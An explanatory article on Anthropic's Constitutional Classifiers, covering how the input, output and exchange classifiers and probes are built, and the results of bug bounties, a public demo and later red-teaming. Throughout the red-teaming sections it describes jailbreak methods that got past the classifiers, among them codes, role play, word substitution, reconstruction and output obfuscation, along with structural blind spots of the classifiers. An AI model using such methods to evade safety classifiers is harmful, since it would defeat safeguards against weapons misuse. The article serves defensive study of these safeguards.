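# Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers paper: method, red-teaming results and deployment costs

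## What is a universal jailbreak, and how did the paper measure one?

Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. They are language models themselves. One reads what the user types, another reads the answer as the guarded model writes it, and either can block help with weapons of mass destruction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method in a preprint of January 2025. The name comes from the constitution, here a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content from which a model generates training examples. (Anthropic uses the same word for a quite different document, the one that sets out Claude's values.)

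Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A model crosses the policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons once it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. In October 2024, alongside version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for safeguarding models that cross this threshold. One of the plan's four layers of defence was a set of classifiers that would read prompts and answers in real time.

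Anthropic already trained Claude to refuse questions about making such weapons, but Claude was still open to jailbreaks, which are prompts or prompting methods that get a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks flood the model with very long prompts, and others change the style of the request, for example with odd capitalisation, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper. A common remedy is to collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them. Sharma and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found that the refusals did not carry over reliably to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to code. Models trained this way also remain vulnerable to published methods such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a compliant assistant. In May 2025, widely known jailbreaks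 could still get round the refusals of most AI models, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

### The definition and the threat behind it

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and extracts highly detailed, specific harmful information. It effectively turns the model into one without safeguards.

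The definition assumes that non-experts gain most from a language model, since experts can already do much of the work. The concern is therefore that a model could raise a non-expert to an expert's level. Sharma and colleagues argue that this would require reliable answers, because a non-expert usually cannot check the science. The model would also have to help with nearly every question on which the person needs guidance, and its help would have to be exact and correct, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a technical procedure.

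Anthropic's later *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which draws on consultations with biosecurity specialists, describes the processes in question as knowledge-intensive, prone to failure and often dependent on at least one bottleneck step. The safeguards report estimates that a non-expert would need guidance through dozens of queries over weeks or months. On this view, a single leaked fact matters little, and Anthropic wrote in a companion announcement that its measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

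The assumption that a novice would depend on the model for a long time could be wrong. A novice might extract a complete plan in a short session and then spend months carrying it out without the model, and Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely that is. It also rates its protection as lower against threats that need only a little guidance. Someone who has most of the skills and lacks one step does not need a universal jailbreak.

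Some experimental evidence supports the demand for detail. In a trial that Anthropic ran with later safeguards, 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience each had to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. A third had only internet search, a third also had a helpful-only model (one trained to be helpful but not to refuse), and the rest had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a working jailbreak to it. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both of the others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against extending the result to all jailbreaks.

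That warning looks justified. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of very hard science questions with and without two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% without a jailbreak to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Because the two results differed so much, they reason that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

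Universality is also a matter of degree. The safeguards report places jailbreaks on a continuous spectrum, and Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth separately from how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. For the 2025 paper, Anthropic had to choose a cut-off, and the choice matters for the headline result. It counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten questions, although a method that answered nine would arguably meet the paper's written definition ("the vast majority"). A year later, Cunningham and colleagues restated the definition as requiring only "a majority".

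### Two systems in one paper

Sharma and colleagues wanted a safeguard that was robust against universal jailbreaks, practical to deploy and flexible. A practical safeguard adds little cost or delay, lets users see the answer as the model writes it, and seldom blocks harmless requests. Flexibility means developers can extend the safeguard to new kinds of harm and new styles of attack.

A classifier that blocks at the slightest suspicion stops more attacks, but it also blocks more innocent questions. The paper's two systems balance robustness and practicality very differently.

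| System | Harm domain | Classifiers built from | Guarded model | How tested | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype system | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Human red teaming in a bug bounty | About 44% refused |
| Chemical-weapons system | Chemical weapons only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Automated jailbreak attempts | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

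Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty pays outsiders who succeed. The claim that thousands of hours of red teaming found no universal jailbreak applies to the prototype system, which refused almost half of ordinary traffic and was not fit for release. The claim of low overhead (0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computing) applies to the chemical-weapons system, which the bug bounty participants never attacked. The paper's abstract gives both results within three sentences, so readers can easily attribute them to one system.

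The two refusal figures also measure slightly different things. The 44% is a share of all traffic, whereas the 0.38 percentage points are an increase over what the model already refused without the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also mention an improved set of CBRN classifiers with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, which they tested only on prompts that red teamers had written against the prototype system.

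### Rubric grading

Judging whether a jailbreak worked requires a standard for how much detail makes an answer harmful. Sharma and colleagues derived theirs from the answers of helpful-only models, which show what an attacker would get without safeguards. They used the following procedure for each harmful question.

1. A helpful-only model answers the question five times.
2. A language model goes through each answer, picks out the key phrases and groups them by topic. An answer typically yields between 8 and 18 topics. Words that already appear in the question do not count.
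3. A language model merges the five lists into a single rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers share.
4. The helpful-only answers get a score against this rubric, one point per topic covered. Their average is called α (alpha). Most such answers cover about two-thirds of the topics.
5. A grading model scores the candidate answer, the one the attacker obtained, in the same way. If that answer is in code or in a foreign language, another model first turns it into plain English.

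The candidate then has to reach a pass mark, and the mark differs between the two systems. In the bug bounty on the prototype system it was half of α, rounded up. In the automated tests of the chemical-weapons system it was a quarter of α, rounded up, or 2 topics if that was more:

bug bounty: ⌈α/2⌉  automated tests: max(2, ⌈α/4⌉)

One rubric from the bug bounty has 12 topics, and helpful-only answers score 9.2 on it on average. An attacker needed at least half that score, 4.6, and so had to cover 5 topics. Under the rule for the automated tests, the pass mark on the same rubric would be only 3, which would let more attacks count as successes. But the automated tests also required a language model to classify the answer as addressing the original question, a check the bug bounty didn't have. "Jailbroken" therefore means something different in each row of the table, and the success rates of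 the two systems are not directly comparable.

Even within one test, the amount of help needed to pass can vary by question. Anthropic published the pass marks for a later public challenge with eight chemical-weapons questions. On one question, the pass mark was 4 and the helpful-only model averaged 9.6, so a passing answer needed about 42% as much detail as that model gave without safeguards. On another, the pass mark was also 4 but the average was 4.4, so a passing answer needed about 91%. Attackers mostly scored just above the pass mark, probably because they moved on to the next question once they passed.

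A more basic weakness is that an answer can match the key topics without being usable. Sharma and colleagues read high-scoring submissions by hand and found many that contained the right terms without the context needed to act on them. One scored 8 out of 12 in reply to a prompt that never named the dangerous substance. Such errors overstate the attackers' success, which makes the bug-bounty result look worse for the defence than it was. Because the rubric comes from a model's answers and not from an expert's, a sound answer that took an unusual route could also score badly, and a mistake shared by most of the helpful-only answers would earn points. The score measures how closely an answer resembles an unguarded model's. It does not measure correctness, which is what a non-expert most needs. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless kept the method a year later, with half the unguarded score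 as the threshold.

### From rubric scores to a fifty-step process

A partly successful jailbreak yields some detailed answers and some thin ones. To estimate how much this helps an attacker, Sharma and colleagues used results from the prototype system in a simple probability model of a long technical process in which every step must succeed. They assumed that an attacker completes a step with probability 0.95 if the answer has as much detail as one from a helpful-only model, 0.5 if it has half the detail, and 0.05 if it has less.

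The best red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so the model gives the attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step. For the other 40% it assumes half the detail and never less, which is generous to the attacker. The average chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

against 0.95 without safeguards. The gap looks modest until it compounds. Over 50 steps the unguarded attacker succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, and the guarded one with probability 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. The ratio is roughly 36,000.

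A typical run gives a larger figure. Of 50 steps, 30 would have full detail and 20 half the detail. Each half-detail step divides the chance of success by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so all 20 divide it by 1.9²⁰, or about 380,000. The ratio of averages is smaller because a few lucky runs, with well over 30 detailed answers, raise the guarded average. Neither figure is in the paper, but both follow from its inputs. Sharma and colleagues sampled from the model and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, which lies between the two.

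Anthropic's researchers call the model illustrative and think its inputs overstate the abilities of real attackers, who would have no feedback from a grader and, in most cases, less skill than the best of more than a hundred participants. But the size of the reduction depends heavily on the number of steps. With the same inputs, a ten-step process gives only an eightfold reduction. The result also depends on how well people can complete a step with less detailed answers. If half the detail were enough to complete a step 80% of the time, the 50-step reduction would drop to about 26-fold.

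The model doesn't account for recovery from errors, whereas a real novice could ask a follow-up question or try again. If the attacker gets one more attempt at each failed step, with the same answer and the same odds of success, the reduction shrinks from about 36,000-fold to about 190-fold.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that every step is equally difficult. If real processes have bottlenecks, as Anthropic reports, the outcome depends on whether the answers that lack detail fall on those steps. A safeguard could do better than the model predicts if it withholds detail at the bottlenecks, or be nearly useless if it withholds detail only on the easy steps.

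The model's most important assumption is that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. At the opposite extreme, an attacker has a 60% chance of holding a method that gives full detail at every step and a 40% chance of holding one that gives half the detail at every step. The overall reduction is then less than twofold, because 60% of attackers face no obstacle. A method that works at every step is a universal jailbreak, so the model's reduction of five orders of magnitude holds only as long as nobody has one.

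## How are the classifiers built, and how do they block an answer?

Anthropic built the prototype system and the chemical-weapons system using the same basic steps, each from its own constitution. The paper includes only the chemical-weapons constitution, and it omits some details of the method for security reasons.

### From a constitution to training data

The harmful part of the constitution concerns Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering them, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks. The much longer harmless part includes ordinary chemistry, from baking to school laboratory work, very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as workout plans. It also includes other crimes, such as making fake IDs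 or ransomware, because these classifiers screen only for chemical weapons. Other harmful requests are left to the guarded model's own training.

Some entries on the harmless list use the same words as the harmful entries, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and getting into a college laboratory. They are presumably there so that the classifiers do not learn to treat a word like "purify" as a sign of a weapon.

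A helpful-only model writes queries for every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another language model filters out accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues found this step crucial because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the output classifier to block refusals.

Anthropic then varied the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combined several of these changes in one example. Each example keeps its label because its meaning stays the same. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an early version of the training set, which dealt with biological weapons, had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful.

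To make the classifiers block fewer harmless requests, Anthropic added a fixed set of benign material to the synthetic examples. The benign material came from outside contractors, not from real users' conversations.

The prototype system's training data also included attacks from automated red teaming. A helpful-only model used descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to write new attacks, many of them long and spread over several turns. At first, many of the attacks that counted as successful drew out an answer to a different question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Anthropic therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped sufficiently with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. It balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these made up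 less than 2% of the training examples.

These data improved the prototype's classifiers, but Anthropic dropped them from the chemical-weapons system because, in preliminary experiments, the innocent questions were too close to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. The attacks did not cause this problem, which may be why Cunningham and colleagues still listed automated red teaming a year later as a way to improve the training data.

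### The input classifier

The input classifier decides by predicting the next word. Anthropic wraps the user's whole input in a template that describes the harm, asks whether any part of the conversation requests or provides it, and ends with the opening words of a reply. The classifier then predicts the word that completes the reply, giving a verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful".

The template also counts any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another code as harmful, even if the coded message has nothing to do with chemistry. A conversation too garbled to understand counts as harmful too.

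This rule protects the output classifier, which receives the answer without the prompt. A prompt that manipulates the guarded model therefore cannot also manipulate the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues credit the output classifier with countering many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot jailbreaking. But an answer in code may be meaningless without the prompt that explains the code, so the input classifier has to catch such prompts first.

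### The output classifier

The output classifier checks an answer while the model is still generating it. At each token (a word or part of a word), a single layer called a linear value head turns the classifier's internal state into one number. A sigmoid function converts that number into an estimated probability that the full answer will be harmful, based on the text so far. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

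For an answer of T tokens, training minimises the following loss:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, …, T

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₖ is the predicted probability of harm after the first k tokens. The binary cross-entropy L_BCE is −ln pₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token loss used to train language models. It acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages overfitting, and its weight λ controls how strong that effect is.

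The simplest choice for pₖ is the current token's own score, σ(zₖ). Every token then contributes its own training signal, which keeps training stable. But in use, a single high score ends the answer, so the highest score so far matters more than the current one. Training on this running maximum reflects how the classifier will work, but the signal then reaches only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues move gradually from one to the other:

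pₖ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ))

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises in a straight line, reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Suppose an answer has four tokens and the threshold is 0.60. With invented scores, the process looks like this:

| Token | Score | Running maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Shown |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Shown |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Answer stops |
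| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Never shown |

The score would fall well below the threshold at the fourth token, but the answer has already stopped by then. The system cannot reverse the decision, because the user never sees the text that might have changed it.

Training with the running maximum accounts for this. If the answer is harmless, using the running maximum instead of each token's own score raises the sum of the four cross-entropy terms from 2.37 to 3.76, because the false alarm at token 3 counts again at token 4. If the answer is harmful, the sum falls from 5.18 to 3.80, because a low score after a correct alarm no longer matters.

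For the chemical-weapons system, Anthropic set the thresholds of the two classifiers together, choosing the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on benign conversations below fixed limits.

### Design experiments

Sharma and colleagues tested several of these choices, mostly on the chemical-weapons system's Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers. They used fixed sets of attacks, so the results do not show how well each design would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

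Value heads did worse than next-token prediction for both classifiers, though the gap was smaller for the output classifier. The researchers suggest that next-token prediction did better because it is closer to what the model learned in its original training, adds no new parameters that might overfit, and allows the template to include an explanation of the task. They still used a value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

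The classifiers worked best when built from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Models trained for harmlessness did worse, probably because that training had already given them a different definition of harm. Such a model might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, whereas the constitution restricts only chemical weapons. Helpful-only models also did worse than base models.

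Adding examples from the harmless part of the constitution improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already included benign examples from the contractors. This is probably because a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from harmful ones can use a stricter threshold without producing more false positives. Removing any one of the three harmless groups (ordinary chemistry, other crimes and everyday requests) hurt performance, especially the output classifier's.

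This result may help explain the prototype's high refusal rate. The paper's appendix lists "explicitly including a harmless constitution" among the improvements made after the prototype, while the main text describes expanding an existing one. If the prototype's harmless constitution was short or missing, that probably contributed to the refusals. But Anthropic also changed the thresholds and the amount of training data at the same time, so the paper doesn't show how much each change mattered.

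Classifiers became more robust as model size increased across five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, and the Haiku classifiers improved substantially with more training data. Using more kinds of augmentation generally helped too. Output classifiers even did better on attacks that used unfamiliar transformations. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations: the transformations altered the prompts, which the output classifier never receives, and the stranger jailbreaks tended to produce poor answers that looked more suspicious.

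The researchers also tried prompting an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with instructions and examples instead of training a classifier. More examples improved the results but made every prompt longer, and this larger model still did not match the smaller trained classifiers.

### Harmful text before the stop

An output classifier could recognise a complete harmful answer and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons system for this on 10,000 complete outputs from jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.70% of them. Where only the output classifier had caught the attempt, the researchers cut off the answer at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. They then used a language model to compare the text before the cut with a helpful-only answer. It classified 117 of these fragments as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

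The system failed to block another 330 outputs. Even if all of these were harmful, harmful text would have reached the user in at most 447 cases, or about 4.5% of attempts. The 1.17% is a share of a total that includes attempts the input classifier had already blocked, so among answers that the output classifier had to stop by itself, the share that leaked before being stopped must have been higher.

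### The exchange classifier and the cascade

The 2025 design has a structural weakness because neither classifier scores the prompt and the answer together. The input classifier scores only the prompt, and the output classifier scores only the answer. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two classes of attack that got past this design. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer. The rule against codes was supposed to cover such cases, but it works only if the input classifier can recognise the code from the prompt alone.

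Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and answer together after each batch of tokens the guarded model writes. Caching means it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. Scoring the prompt and answer together also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the reassembled pieces often resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

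Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier without special training, by running their input classifier on the answers as well. It withstood human red teaming better than the old design, but access to the prompt may not explain all of the improvement, because the exchange classifier in that comparison was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced.

Running a larger model on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers next built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a second classifier roughly three times its size, which makes the final decision. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because they lead only to a second check. Missed attacks are more serious because, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned in 2025, a prompt that the weaker first stage misclassifies as safe never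 reaches the stronger one.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist (messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computing) and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The result rules out a general guarantee for such filters, but the models in the proof are specially constructed, so it does not show how often real classifiers fail.

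### Reading the model's own activations

Anthropic next used the guarded model's internals, mainly to save computing. A linear probe combines the model's activations, the numbers it already computes as it processes text, into a single score for harmfulness. This takes several orders of magnitude less computing than running even a small separate classifier, so the probe can score every token of every exchange.

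Cunningham and colleagues also changed the loss. Harmful and harmless answers often begin alike. If half of the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. The new loss first averages z over a window of 16 tokens, so that one stray high value does not trigger a block. It then weights each position's cross-entropy by

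wₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where z now stands for the averaged value, the sum runs over all positions j, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. With τ = 1, the researchers' setting, and no averaging, the four invented scores above would get weights of about 2%, 11%, 82% and 5%. A harmless opening with a low score therefore costs almost nothing, even if the answer later becomes harmful, while a confident false alarm costs a lot. On fixed attack data, probes trained this way did better than probes trained with the 2025 method of shifting to the running maximum. The comparison covered only probes, so it does not show that the original output classifier would have improved as much.

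In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe replaces the small classifier as the first stage. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In the experiments behind this design, the researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they used to measure success, which inflates the result. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on how the weights were chosen.

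Anthropic's researchers have differed on how well a probe would resist a direct attack. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had cautioned that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. The full system later did well in red teaming, but those tests covered the probe and classifier together, so they don't show how robust the probe is on its own.

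Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude to look for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that prompts Claude to assess the whole conversation and give it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment can help Anthropic find attacks and improve its other classifiers, but it comes after the response, so it cannot block that response.

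## Did anyone break the system?

In the paper's bug bounty, attackers found no universal jailbreak of the prototype system, apart from one apparent success that Anthropic attributed to a software bug. In later tests, attackers found universal jailbreaks of several other versions, including one that Anthropic had deployed.

### The bug bounty on the prototype system

Anthropic ran the bounty for two months through HackerOne, which manages such programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing them for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Most had jailbroken language models before, and some hunted bugs full time. Sharma and colleagues count 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

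Participants had to find one method that would make the guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions. Anthropic picked questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves, and it told participants how the system was designed. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all.

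The hours of effort are an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of equal length and assumed that a participant worked throughout any block in which they sent a query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey, then applied it to everyone. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is roughly the bottom of that interval. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the estimate, although their payment for the survey did not depend on their answers.

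The interval is wide because the researchers tested the method on people it had not been fitted to. They repeatedly fitted the block length to 45 of the respondents and predicted the total for the other 24. To contain the true total 90% of the time, the interval had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the resampled estimates, since the usual range, from the 5th to the 95th, would have been far too narrow.

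By the mean estimate, each active participant spent about 26 hours on the task, and the programme paid about $20 an hour. Someone determined to build a weapon might work much longer.

Participants submitted 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 17 as not applicable, 9 for attacking the wrong domain and 2 that participants had resubmitted, leaving 85. None of these contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six. At the full level of detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

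The result depends heavily on the requirement to answer all ten questions. More than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest, so at most four reports could have achieved a perfect score. An attacker who collected all the reports would still have had passing answers to all ten questions. That would not count as a universal jailbreak, because it takes several methods. Sharma and colleagues accept that attackers can combine methods, but they only combined reports from the same participant.

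One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the system had kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. They blamed the implementation and did not count the report as a success. That is reasonable in a test of the classification method, but an attacker gains just as much from a faulty implementation as from a faulty classifier. Cunningham and colleagues later called reliable infrastructure a security requirement because they too had found that bugs could work as jailbreaks. Classifiers can also fail to protect a model because they are switched off. In August 2026, The Next Web reported such a case under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

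### Beating the grader instead of the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues believe the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded harmful questions until they looked innocent. Others prompted very long answers that covered rubric topics through sheer volume. None of the successful attacks used established universal jailbreaks, which leave the harmful intent explicit.

A further experiment supports this view. The researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a helpful-only model, which had no safeguards to overcome, and only about 16% produced a passing answer. Many of the prompts had therefore probably drifted from the original questions.

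Participants earned money for rubric points, and many seem to have found it easier to fool the grader than to get truly harmful answers past the classifiers. If the researchers are right about this, the prototype was more robust than its results suggest, but the test was also weaker, because some of the 4,720 hours went into attacking the grader. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many reports succeeded this way, so readers cannot correct the scores for it.

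The payouts also gave participants no financial reason to improve an answer beyond half detail, which already earned the full reward. The maximum of six fully detailed answers may therefore show where people stopped trying, not the most they could have obtained. The 60% chance of full detail in the paper's fifty-step model comes from that maximum, so the model is less conservative than it appears. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

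### The public demo of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question, and an automated grader told users whether they had passed. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic based its main results on the 339 who passed at least one level, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

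Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but without a method that qualified as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the prizes only on the third day, so no prize was on offer for part of the five days in which nobody succeeded.

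The most successful strategies included codes, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. The codes worked against the output classifier, and Anthropic later built the exchange classifier to fix this weakness.

Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to beat than a real deployment. The grader gave users quick feedback, whereas a real attacker would have to test an answer by trying to carry out its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo. In a real deployment, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against a new attack.

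The argument about feedback is strong for novices but weaker for attackers who have enough training to recognise a good answer. Rapid response helps only if Anthropic notices the attack. Someone developing a jailbreak will probably trigger the classifiers many times, but someone who obtains a finished method may not trigger them at all.

The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on one question, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

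Anthropic didn't say in its announcement which of the paper's classifiers guarded the demo. The subject, the timing and the guarded model all fit the chemical-weapons system. If the demo used that system, the low deployment costs reported in the paper are for classifiers that the public broke within a week.

Several differences could explain why the demo and the bug bounty had different outcomes despite taking roughly the same effort. Demo users could have their answers graded repeatedly, while bounty participants normally got one retry. The demo also covered a single domain and had many more participants. Its classifiers were probably less strict than the bounty's prototype, since the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

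The paper reports no universal jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's 2026 post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one. The post doesn't explain the difference, but both statements can be true if the bug bounty was the demo, as it probably was. The demo took place after the paper appeared in January 2025, offered prizes and produced exactly one clear universal jailbreak. The post also gives the chemical-weapons system's overhead figure as the first generation's.

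### Tests of the later designs

Cunningham and colleagues then tested four designs, including a deployable version of the original pair of classifiers. Like the prototype, this version covered CBRN weapons, but it used smaller models and much looser thresholds.

Each test had eight questions, and an answer still needed at least half the detail to pass. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five questions. By that standard, some of the nine best reports on the prototype would probably have counted too.

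| Design | Guarded model | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

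Four of the 13 attacks on the original design got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail. The attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. That is about as long as the average active participant had spent on the prototype, so the prototype's clean result did not carry over to a version Anthropic could deploy. The exchange classifier also had one universal jailbreak, but it took 100 hours to find.

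Bounty participants found no jailbreak that got a model guarded by the cascade to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Bounty participants had missed these jailbreaks in more than half a million queries. FAR.AI, a research group that tests safeguards, reportedly found a universal jailbreak of the protections Anthropic launched with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 in only six hours.

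The production system did best. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. However, this test was much smaller, with 198,000 queries compared with 695,000 for the original design. At the original design's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, a test this small would turn up about one on average, and none about a third of the time.

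The vulnerability counts are also too small to rank the designs with confidence. If the production system were as easy to break per query as the original design, it would still do this well or better about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the original, a result that good would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time. These calculations treat each query as an independent attempt, but one person may send thousands of similar queries, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

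The conditions also changed between tests. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, which partly corrected the incentive problem of the first bounty. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the newer designs' results more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, and participants may have looked for or reported fewer of these because the rewards were lower.

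Government testers also attacked some versions of the system. Both papers acknowledge the UK's AI Security Institute for red teaming, and the 2026 paper also acknowledges the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither reports these testers' results separately.

### Changes in late 2026

By mid-2026, Anthropic was also using classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around these safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended everyone's access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The method was not a universal jailbreak by the 2025 paper's definition, but it led to almost three weeks without access to the model.

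Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Because the 99% figure covers only one known technique, it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. At that point nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

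*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic revised the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for harm.

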